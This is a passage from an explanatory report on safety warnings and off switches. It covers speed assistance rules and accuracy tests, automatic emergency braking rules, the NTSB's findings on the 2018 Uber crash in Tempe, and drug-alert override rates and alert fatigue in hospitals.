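The underlying law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019). Its preamble explains why drivers should be able to switch speed assistance off. All its examples involve false warnings or unsuitable feedback caused by bad weather, conflicting markings at roadworks, or road signs that are misleading, defective or missing.

The approval test leaves out most of these conditions. To get a car approved, its maker must show that the system gets the speed limit right for at least 90% of the distance driven, and for at least 80% on each of three types of road. This requirement applies only where the signs are undamaged and in plain view, and when there is no fog, heavy rain or snow. In other conditions, the driver's main remedy is to switch the system off.

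None of the lawmakers' examples involves a driver who wants to exceed the limit. That driver doesn't need to switch the system off, because it must always let drivers go faster. They can ignore the beep, or press harder on a pedal that pushes back.

If a driver turns the system off, it must be on again the next time the car starts, although manufacturers may leave it off if nobody has opened the driver's door in between. This helps when a driver forgets to turn the system back on, but it only adds a daily chore for someone who turns it off every morning.

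Switching off speed assistance may take very little effort. The European Parliament and Council require drivers to carry out a sequence of actions to switch off automatic braking or emergency lane-keeping, one system at a time. They do not require this for speed assistance, although ETSC asked for such a requirement while the Commission was drafting the technical rules. The European Cyclists' Federation (ECF) warned that drivers could press the switch in the same movement as starting the car, and would do so almost automatically if the warning was a sound.

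Makers may also offer milder choices, such as a button that mutes a single warning or a setting that turns off the sound but keeps the flashing symbol. The mute button seems better for occasional mistakes, since the driver can silence one wrong warning and still hear the next.

### Wrong limits and unwelcome ones

Drivers complain about speed warnings for two different reasons. Sometimes the system gets the limit wrong, as when the camera reads the 30 sign on a side road and a driver doing a legal 60 km/h gets a warning. At other times the warning is correct, but the driver wants to go faster anyway.

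Only the first complaint is about accuracy. Better cameras and maps would not fix the second and might well make it worse, because a system that missed fewer limits would detect speeding more often.

How often a driver hears false or unwanted warnings depends on driving style as well as on the equipment. The system warns only when the car is above the limit it has detected, so a driver who never exceeds the real limit will hear a warning only when the detected limit is too low. All the warnings this driver hears will be false, however good the system is, which gives the most careful drivers the most reason to think it is broken. Someone who habitually drives 10% over the limit will hear mostly correct warnings but may consider all of them useless.

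A correct speed warning is a nuisance alarm, in the sense used so far, if the driver already knows they are speeding. But the warning is also meant to protect other people. When a driver silences it outside a school, much of the added risk falls on the children crossing the road.

### Thatcham's test of three cars

In June 2026 Thatcham Research, the British insurers' car assessor, published results from road tests of three cars with speed assistance. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports that Thatcham scored each car both by distance, as in the EU approval test, and by whether the system was right at each change of limit. The worst car had the right limit for 91.3% of the distance, just above the EU's 90% threshold, but was right at only 74.3% of changes. The best scored 98.39% by distance and 90.3% by changes. According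 to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, the worst was an MG ZS and the best a BMW i5, and Thatcham disregarded delays of up to two seconds.

A made-up journey of 100 km shows how one car can earn two such different scores:

| Road | Distance | New limits | Limits misread | Distance with wrong limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 40 km | 1 | 0 | 0 km |
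| Country roads | 40 km | 5 | 2 | 6 km |
| Towns | 20 km | 6 | 1 | 3 km |
| Whole journey | 100 km | 12 | 3 | 9 km |

The system has the right limit for 91 of the 100 km, so it scores 91% by distance. It also meets the 80% requirement on every type of road, with 100% on the motorway and 85% on each of the others. But it has misread three of the twelve limits, so it scores 75% by changes. The scores differ because the misread limits cover an average of 3 km each, while the nine correct ones average about 10 km, including one that covers 40 km of motorway.

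The driver has no reason to notice the display during those 40 km, because it keeps showing the same correct number. People pay attention to the limit mainly when it changes, and on this journey one new limit in four is wrong. At 60 km/h, driving 3 km with the wrong limit on display takes three minutes. The driver may get a false alarm if the displayed limit is too low, but if it is too high, they can speed without a warning and may never find out.

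All three of Thatcham's cars also displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Software should be able to remove these errors easily by discarding any number that isn't a legal limit in that country. Until then, they probably damage trust more than equally frequent errors whose cause drivers can see. In Lees and Lee's simulator, drivers put up with useless alarms if they could see the cause, but a driver shown a 5 mph limit would see no reason for it on the road. In a car whose cruise control follows the detected limit, a misreading can also cause sudden braking or acceleration.

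Thatcham concludes that drivers lose confidence in systems like these and switch them off. That fits the experiments on false alarms, but the test measured the cars' accuracy, not how often their owners used the off switch. Three cars are also a small sample, although Thatcham considers their systems representative of 10% of those in new cars. (Awan and Autocar both describe speed assistance as compulsory in Britain too. According to Highways News' *New car speed limiter demanded by EU cannot be turned off permanently*, from the week the EU rule took full effect, British law did not require it, and makers fitted it because they sell so many of the same cars in the EU.)

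### Who leaves the warnings on

Since July 2024, EU approval authorities have had to pass on carmakers' figures for how much of the time drivers keep speed assistance on. The figures may come from test fleets or from owners who agree to share their data. Owners who agree may be more patient with safety equipment than most.

IIHS has independently counted how many cars have speed warnings switched on, though only in American cars that keep their last setting. In the 2023 dealership study that also covered lane systems, Cox and colleagues found the visual warning on in 70% of 1,214 vehicles. Of the 763 that could also sound a warning, only 14% had the sound on.

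Factory settings explain part of the difference in use between the visual warning and the sound. According to the 2017 manual for the Mazda CX-5, the car left the factory with the limit displayed and the warnings off. Among the Mazdas in the study, 22% had the visual warning on and 2% had the sound on. Three of the five Honda versions had the visual warning on from the factory, and far more Hondas than Mazdas had it on. An owner who never opened the menu would be counted as using the visual warning in those Hondas but not in the Mazdas. So the 14% may partly reflect how few people look for a sound warning to turn on, and it can't show how many would turn one off if it were on from the factory.

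In a separate IIHS survey, more than 60% of American drivers said they would accept a warning with sound. About 80% would accept one that started at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% would accept one that started at 1 or 2 mph over. The EU in effect requires the setting that Americans like least, because carmakers may add a tolerance of no more than 3% above the limit before the warning starts.

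A flat 10 mph margin would be a poor alternative because it would allow 35 mph on a 25 mph street, and a pedestrian's risk of dying rises sharply between those speeds. Cox and colleagues suggest a percentage instead. A warning set at 11% over the limit would sound at about 28 mph on the 25 mph street and about 78 mph on a 70 mph highway. They also want the sound on when the customer collects the car, because visual warnings are easy to miss and audible ones reduce speeding.

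### New tests in Europe and America

Euro NCAP, the organisation that gives European cars their safety stars, had rated speed assistance "adequate" in both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, the range that includes the i5. Until 2025 its road test used a route of only 100 km, according to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*. Since 2026 its testers have driven each model over 2,000 km in at least three European countries, using cameras, radar and laser sensors to determine the real speed limit at every point.

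Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) offers two points for accuracy by distance and two for accuracy at each event. An event is any change in the real or displayed limit, so a phantom 5 mph reading counts as an error even where there is no sign. The event score matters because at least 60% of the route in each country is highway, where a car can easily build up distance. The distance score must exceed 80%. The event threshold is written as "> 80 -10%", which appears to mean 80% with a ten-point allowance. If so, a car that repeated the MG's 74.3% would still earn the two event points.

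Euro NCAP also makes switching off harder than the law does. The limit display and the flashing warning must be on at the start of every journey, and one short push of a button must not turn them off. Makers can sell a car without meeting these conditions, but they give up points. McNamara (2026) reports in *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped* that Euro NCAP has come to see annoyance as a safety problem in itself.

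IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), a draft published in June, focuses on settings and warnings. A tester turns speed assistance off, restarts the car and checks that the system has come back on. The tester then drives past speed-limit signs on a closed track at 5 to 9, 10 to 14 and at least 15 mph over limits of 25 and 45 mph to see how the car responds. The protocol doesn't test speeds 1 or 2 mph over the limit, so American carmakers can still allow the small margin that drivers say they want. The tests use clean signs on a dry track in daylight, so they show little about accuracy on ordinary roads. IIHS will not set its rating scale until after the first round of tests.

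### The case for default-on warnings

IIHS puts American deaths in speed-related crashes at 11,288 in 2024, or 29% of all road deaths. Small differences in speed matter more than drivers tend to assume, because a car's energy rises with the square of its speed. A car carries 21% more energy at 55 km/h than at 50. The European Commission bases its case on this kind of effect, arguing that even slightly slower driving prevents some crashes and makes others less severe.

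There is good evidence that warnings slow people down. In the largest trial, which IIHS summarises, several thousand Swedish drivers used different versions of speed assistance for more than a year, and speeding fell with every version. In an American study, frequent speeders who volunteered to drive with a warning that came on at 8 mph over the limit spent much less time above that speed. Cox and colleagues cite an estimate that widespread use of audible warnings would reduce fatal crashes by about 5%.

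That 5% is a forecast, and it would shrink as drivers switched the warning off. If half of them did so and were otherwise like the rest, about 2.5% would remain. But the drivers who speed more than others probably have the most reason to switch it off, so the remainder would probably be smaller.

This is also the best argument for having the warning on at every start. The Mazda figures suggest that few drivers will turn it on if they have to find it in a menu. Under the European rule, a driver who wants less protection has to press a button once a trip, which is a small burden compared with the risk to other people. The rule is hardest to defend where the system is often wrong, because it puts the same burden on careful drivers who are tired of false alarms.

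### The seat-belt interlock

American regulators once tried something much stricter. From August 1973, federal rules led carmakers to fit nearly all new cars with a starter interlock, so the engine would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. More people wore belts in these cars, but the device was widely hated. The passenger seat sensor responded to weight, so a bag of groceries could keep the car from starting. Drivers had to buckle up just to move the car out of the garage. Many owners disconnected the interlock or paid a mechanic to do it.

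In October 1974, little more than a year after the rule took effect, Congress barred regulators from requiring the interlock. It also barred them from requiring a belt buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds, so the backlash against the interlock limited a milder safeguard too. The EU has required belt reminders for the driver's seat in new cars since 2014, and for all front and rear seats in newly approved models since September 2019.

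The European speed rule is less likely to provoke such a revolt, because the car always starts and the driver can ignore the warning or turn it off. But a car that misreads one limit in four can annoy drivers every few minutes, while the interlock usually annoyed them once a trip.

### The 2027 review

The Commission gave itself until 31 December 2025 to assess how well the different kinds of feedback work. By July 2027 it must report on the whole set of vehicle safety measures, including how reliable speed assistance is and how convenient drivers find the systems. ETSC (2026) welcomes the commitment to evaluate the measures but wants the law revised soon afterwards. Together, the measures were supposed to prevent 25,000 deaths over 15 years, and ETSC argues that some of the technical standards are too weak to achieve that, partly because of industry pressure.

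Thatcham wants the approval test to score systems at each change of limit, and the review would be the obvious time to add this. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a ten-year freeze on new safety requirements for small electric cars, which would presumably exempt them from a stricter accuracy test. ETSC opposes the freeze because these cars will mostly drive in towns, where they share the road with pedestrians and cyclists. Limits also change most often in towns.

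## Automatic emergency braking and the 2018 Tempe crash

Few drivers turn off automatic emergency braking, even in cars that let them. In March 2018, however, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its factory-fitted emergency braking was off. Uber had set the braking to switch off automatically whenever the company's own software was driving. The person in the driver's seat had not touched the setting.

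### Why drivers leave it on

Forward collision warning uses radar, a camera or both to track what is ahead. It divides the gap by the speed at which the gap is closing to get the time to collision, so a car 30 metres behind another and gaining on it by 15 metres per second has two seconds left. If the time gets too short, the car warns the driver. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond.

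In the 2023 dealership count, Cox and colleagues found emergency braking switched on in 93% of the 293 vehicles in which it stays off once the driver turns it off. Ford F-150 pickups had the lowest rate of use, with the whole system off in 14% of them. Some Hyundais and Kias let drivers keep the warning and turn off only the braking, but just 3% of those cars were set that way.

The 293 vehicles are a small and unusual subset of the 2,384 in the study, mostly older models plus a pickup that has a switch for a special reason. In most newer cars from these makers, the driver can't turn the braking off, or it comes back on at the next start, so the count is weak evidence of what drivers of those cars would choose. But in the 2016 count, made when permanent off settings were more common, front-crash systems were also on in 93% of cars.

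Drivers probably leave collision-prevention systems on mainly because they rarely activate. Lane warnings sound far more often in normal driving, and drivers in surveys find them more annoying. It may also help that emergency braking slows the car instead of only warning the driver. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because nearly all the early Hondas had their collision system on even though it could only warn.

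Automatic braking gives considerable protection to drivers who leave it on. Cox and colleagues cite five studies in which warning and braking together reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by up to half. Lane systems achieve much less. Scharber's correction for switched-off systems makes little difference for braking. If 93% of drivers have it on and equipped cars have 50% fewer of these crashes, the reduction with the system on is about 54%.

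### Rules on the off switch

Ford lets F-150 owners switch off automatic emergency braking because a snow plough fixed to the front bumper can interfere with it. It may also need to be off when a car is on a tow rope or a workshop's rolling road. In each case the sensors can mistake something harmless for an obstacle, and the person in charge knows that this can happen.

UN Regulation 152, which Europe applies to cars and vans, lets carmakers fit an off switch for automatic emergency braking. Using the switch must take at least two deliberate actions, and the system must turn back on the next time the car starts. The driver can also override a single intervention by steering or flooring the accelerator. Under the regulation, false warnings and false braking should not be so common that they encourage drivers to switch the system off. Amendments from 2021, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*,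 added provisions for cars that deactivate the braking automatically and changed how false reactions are assessed.

The American standard, FMVSS 127, is stricter. It bars carmakers from fitting a control whose only purpose is to turn emergency braking off. AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking* reports that the standard gives police vehicles some flexibility but forbids repair shops from making a car non-compliant. An owner who dislikes the braking therefore can't simply pay a mechanic to disconnect it, the way many owners did with the seat-belt interlock.

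The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued the standard in May 2024. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake at speeds of up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and up to 45 mph when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

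Carmakers petitioned against the rule, and the president of their trade association predicted that it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to give major carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate. The agency explains in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. It also asks for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. The September 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA makes the change final. Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and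 Auto Safety, a campaign group, calling the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

### Braking for no reason

Needless hard braking on a motorway is more dangerous than a needless beep because the vehicle behind may not stop in time, which can cause the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent. Designers therefore have a strong reason to make the system wait until a collision is nearly certain.

Automatic braking can wait longer at low speeds. Suppose a car can brake at 0.9 g (nine-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity) and a driver needs about 0.9 seconds to swerve two metres sideways. From 25 mph, the car stops in about 7 metres, so it can start braking as late as 0.6 seconds before the expected impact, when the driver no longer has time to swerve. From 62 mph, it needs about 44 metres and must start braking 1.6 seconds before impact. A driver who was about to change lanes still has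 time to do so, and will regard the braking as a mistake. Requiring cars to avoid collisions at higher speeds therefore makes unwanted braking more likely, unless the software gets better at predicting what will happen next.

The American standard includes two tests for false braking. According to JD Supra's description of the 2023 proposal, the car must not brake unnecessarily when it drives over a steel trench plate, the kind used to cover roadworks, or when it passes between other vehicles. These are sensible minimum checks, but a system could pass both and still brake for a shadow or a bridge.

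Drivers' complaints are harder to interpret. In 2023, NHTSA was investigating about 250,000 Freightliner Cascadia trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road, or about one complaint for every 14,000 trucks, according to Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles*. Many drivers never file a complaint, so the true number of incidents is probably higher, though some of the 18 may have had a cause that the driver missed. Regulators take even a few such reports seriously, but these complaints aren't enough to establish how often the trucks braked for nothing.

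The same year, NHTSA (2023) proposed requiring heavy trucks to keep emergency braking on while operating. A trucker whose vehicle had braked for no reason would then have no lawful way to prevent it from happening again. The case for removing an off switch depends on how strong the evidence is that false braking is rare, which is one reason the data NHTSA now wants are important.

### The safeguards Uber removed

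Uber's developers also worried about false braking, so they made the car wait before it braked. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the resulting crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the fullest technical account.

The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. It came from the factory with a collision warning and emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person was driving, but they switched off automatically when Uber's software took over. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the Volvo's brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

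Uber's software could brake by itself, but in an emergency it held back braking for one second. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over. No sound or light alerted the operator when the delay started.

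If the danger remained after that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. If hard braking would only make the impact less severe, the software was designed to sound an alert and begin slowing the car gently instead.

A one-second delay filters out false alarms because a phantom obstacle is more likely than a real one to vanish in that time. But a car travelling at 43 mph covers 19 metres in a second, and Uber relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies during the delay.

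Uber had also reduced the number of people watching in each test car. Until the autumn of 2017, one person sat behind the wheel and another noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator, with a tablet to make note-taking easier. Needing only one person per car allowed it to run more cars.

### The last six seconds

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, the car was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, well away from any crosswalk. The operator was alone in the car, streaming a television show on her phone.

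| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman; the software classes her as a vehicle, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Classed as an unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Classed as a vehicle, standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Still a vehicle, now expected to drive along the next lane |
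| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Class alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Classed as a bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Still a bicycle, now expected to ride along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering round it is no longer possible, and the one-second delay begins |
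| About 1 | 43 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the software starts a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turns the wheel, which disengages the software |

The operator first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before then, mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software failed to predict where she would go. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore treated her as a series of new objects, either standing still or travelling along a lane, when she was walking steadily across the road. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, though Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

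The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It limited the build-up of braking to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. A rough calculation suggests that braking immediately within those limits would still have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35, and that the faster build-up Uber later allowed would have cut it to below 30. Braking was therefore worthwhile even though the car could not have avoided the collision.

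The Volvo's own emergency braking system would probably have done better. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman moved. The system gave a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 of the simulations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an obvious interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors in its model. But Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a test track, using a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

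### What the board found

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The operator had looked down towards where she kept her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in about the final three minutes.

The board treated this as a typical effect of over-reliance, which it calls automation complacency. People monitor automation poorly, and they get worse at it as failures become rarer. The operator had completed this route 73 times in automated mode, and each uneventful trip gave her more reason to think the car could drive safely without her.

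Uber could have noticed, because a camera in each car recorded the operator. But supervisors rarely looked at the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's before the crash. In the preceding year, the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber found that many violations despite checking infrequently, so it should have known that its operators were an unreliable last line of defence.

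The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to address complacency as contributing causes, and blamed all of them on an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the woman's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection by disabling the Volvo systems, without replacing all of their functions.

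### An organisation at the off switch

A driver who turns off lane-keeping usually knows it is off, has their own reason for doing so and can turn it back on. In Tempe, the company chose to turn off the Volvo's automatic braking, and the operator could restore it only by taking over the driving herself. The woman crossing the road, who had no say in that choice, was killed, and prosecutors later criminally charged the operator.

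Each of the company's decisions also seemed defensible on its own, but relied on a protection that another decision had weakened. Turning off the Volvo's braking seemed acceptable because Uber's software could brake. Delaying the software's braking seemed acceptable because an operator was watching, and one operator seemed enough because the tablet had simplified the work. The NTSB similarly says that removing the second operator mattered more because the car had already lost other safeguards.

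Drivers of ordinary cars can grow tired of false alarms, but in the Tempe car the developers expected them and suppressed the response in advance. The operator therefore never experienced false braking or saw how often the software could not reliably identify what lay ahead. Braking for obstacles that weren't there would have made the ride unpleasant, but it might have kept her watching the road.

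### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, in December 2018. By then, Uber and Volvo had solved the two engineering problems that had led Uber to switch off the car's warning and emergency braking. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency, and the companies had worked out which system should control the brakes when both tried to. The Volvo's warning and braking systems now stayed on while Uber's software drove.

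Uber also gradually shortened the one-second delay and then removed it. The software could now brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact, and the braking could build up four times as fast. It kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the time of the actual impact and braked in time to avoid her.

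Each car again carried two people. If the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, a camera-based system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in that seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two.

Uber told the NTSB that removing the delay had not increased false braking. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, and a car at that speed can wait much longer before it has to brake. The result therefore doesn't show that Uber could have removed the delay in Tempe, where it had tested at 45 mph, without the false braking its developers had feared.

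## Drug warnings and bedside alarms in hospitals

Hospitals mostly let their staff see or hear every warning, whereas Uber's developers kept the software's false alarms from the operator of the Tempe car. A doctor ordering drugs clicks through pop-up warnings all day, and a nurse in intensive care works among monitors that sound every few minutes. Both disregard most of these warnings, often for good reasons, so it is hard to tell the justified decisions from the careless ones.

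### How a prescription triggers a warning

When a doctor enters a drug order on a hospital computer, the software compares it with the other drugs, allergies, age, kidney function and test results in the patient's record. If the order matches a stored rule, the software shows a warning. The rules for drug interactions come from a database of risky pairs, with a severity rating and advice for each. According to *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* (Davis, 2005), the doctor can then go ahead, change the order, cancel it, or order more laboratory tests. Going ahead with the order unchanged is called an override.

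For example, the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Septra or Bactrim) makes bleeding more likely in people who take warfarin, a drug that stops blood from clotting, so the software warns about the combination. But the doctor may already know this and have planned extra blood tests, which makes the warning a nuisance alarm. The software also gives false alarms, for instance when the record lists an allergy the patient doesn't have.

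The databases also disagree with one another. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared three of them on warfarin-type drugs and found that they differed more over what the doctor should do than over how severe an interaction was. A doctor who prescribes the same two drugs can therefore be told to avoid the combination in one hospital and only to monitor the patient in another.

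### Four in five warnings overridden

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction warnings in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*. The pooled override rate was 79.8% (uncertainty range 73% to 87%). *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), an earlier review of 16 studies, reported a rate of 90%, which stayed high even where hospitals had greatly reduced the number of warnings.

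Neither average is a good guide to any one hospital. The studies in the newer review ranged from 55% to 96%. In the earlier review, the I² statistic, which estimates the share of variation between studies that is not due to chance, was 100%.

Some of the variation comes from how researchers count overrides. The easy method is to count each click on "proceed" as an override. The slower method is to read the patient's chart and see whether the doctor changed the prescription afterwards, perhaps by lowering the dose an hour later. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, found three studies that had used both methods on the same warnings. In one, the acceptance rate was 18% by clicks and 47% by charts, so the override rate was either 82% or 53%. On average, the acceptance rate was about twice as high by charts as by clicks.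 Reading charts may overstate the effect of the warnings, because some of those doctors would have changed the prescription anyway.

### How many overrides were right

Before doctors at one hospital could override a drug interaction warning, they had to contact a pharmacist, hear the reasons against the combination and obtain a password that changed every day. They still overrode 65.3% of the warnings, according to *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. They can't have been clicking by reflex, so a high override rate does not by itself show that people have stopped paying attention.

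Researchers assess whether overrides are appropriate by having pharmacists or doctors review patients' charts and judge each override against written criteria. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) covers 23 studies of overrides, many of which used this method. The table uses results from one of them, a study of outpatients between 2009 and 2011 by Nanji and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the other two.

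| Warning about | Overridden | Overrides judged right | Wrong overrides as a share of all warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Same drug ordered twice | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |
| Drug not on the approved list | 85% | 57% | 37% |

Doctors overrode allergy warnings and kidney warnings about equally often, but nearly all the allergy overrides were right and most of the kidney overrides were wrong. A hospital that tracked only override rates would not see this difference, and might cut both kinds of warning to reduce the burden on its doctors.

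The difference probably comes from what the doctor already knows. Many allergy warnings concern a drug the patient has taken before without trouble. A kidney warning often depends on a recent laboratory result, which the doctor may not have seen.

These judgments are less solid than they look in the table. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices over the same three years, and also found that doctors overrode 60% of interaction warnings. Its reviewers judged 68% of the overrides right, against 12% in Nanji's study, even though they picked their 496 cases from the 62 clinicians who overrode the most. Another team, studying an intensive care unit, approved of 82% of overrides of interaction warnings and 87.5% of overrides of kidney warnings. Reviewers on the same team nearly always agreed, which suggests that the results depend heavily on how strict each team's criteria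 were.

The reasons doctors give don't settle the matter either. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* covers one hospital where doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction warnings. The most common reason they gave was that they would monitor the patient. Hussain and colleagues cite a study that checked such promises and found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of cases. In the other cases, some doctors may have meant to monitor the patient but been too busy, and others no doubt just picked the first reason on the list.

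### Measuring alert fatigue

Hospital staff and researchers usually blame high override rates on alert fatigue, but hardly anyone has defined it precisely enough to measure. Ray, Wilson and colleagues, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), examined 22 systematic reviews covering warnings to doctors. Only one review had an operational definition, meaning a rule for deciding whether fatigue was present. That rule counted warnings, which measures the supposed cause of fatigue rather than fatigue itself.

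Trials of new warnings rarely measure alert fatigue. Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)*, examined 106 randomised trials of decision support. Of the 96 that used alerts, 14 measured fatigue or included questions about it. Only six of the 106 trials mentioned what other decision support the hospital already used, so readers usually can't tell whether a new warning was a doctor's second or fiftieth of the day.

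Ray and colleagues propose calling a pattern fatigue only if people's rate of appropriate responses falls from an established baseline and stays down. As a rough test, they suggest that a doctor who has stopped reading warnings should override every kind at about the same rate, useful or not. If the rates differ a lot by type, the doctor is still reading and may be misjudging some of the risks. Override rates for the six kinds of warning in the table above ranged from 29% to 85%, which looks more like doctors misjudging certain risks than ignoring every warning, at least for the duplicate orders.

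The remedy depends on why a doctor dismisses warnings. Fewer warnings would help a doctor worn down by the number of them. A doctor who underestimates kidney damage needs a clearer explanation of the risk, and cutting the kidney warnings would make that problem worse.

### Repeated reminders in New York

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) made the best attempt to separate the possible causes of alert fatigue. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records included about 1.27 million reminders, for instance to give a vaccine or test a diabetic patient, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug warnings a year, and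 accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the warnings.

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for why people respond less to warnings. The overload theory is that people have to pick out the useful warnings from a large number of mostly useless ones. The desensitisation theory is that people respond well to a new warning at first, then gradually stop noticing it.

The results favoured the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per patient visit. If a clinician with two reminders per visit accepted 30% of them, one with three would be expected to accept about 21%, and one with four about 15%. The clinician with four reminders would therefore accept about as many per visit as the clinician with two, roughly 0.6.

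About a quarter of reminders and almost a third of drug warnings had already appeared that year to the same clinician for the same patient. Each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats went with a 10% fall in acceptance. Clinicians who had overridden a drug warning once overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time, understandably, since the repeats contained nothing they hadn't already considered. But someone still had to dismiss each one.

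How many patients a clinician saw made no difference. Responses to new reminders generally didn't fade either. Six reminders were introduced during the study, and responses peaked early and then dropped for only one, for flu vaccination, probably because many patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by late winter. But six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. Ancker and colleagues mention a trial in which doctors' responses to a request to recruit patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

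The study compared clinicians with each other and did not change which reminders they saw. Clinicians who receive more reminders tend to have sicker patients, for whom a routine reminder may matter less. The researchers adjusted for how many illnesses patients had, but did not read the charts to see which reminders deserved a response. The figures are good evidence that acceptance falls as the number of reminders rises, but weaker evidence of how much it would rise if a hospital removed some of them.

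An obvious first step is to stop repeating warnings that a doctor has already considered. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines warnings that certain painkillers may be a poor fit for a patient's genes. It found that doctors paid more attention to these warnings if more than about 13 months had passed since the last prescription, and it suggests letting doctors "snooze" a warning for a year.

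### The San Francisco overdose

In July 2013 a 16-year-old boy, Pablo Garcia, went into the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections, and Septra was one of his regular medicines. That evening a nurse gave him about 39 Septra tablets instead of one. UCSF (2015) interviewed Robert Wachter, who headed its division of hospital medicine and had reconstructed the error for his book *The Digital Doctor*.

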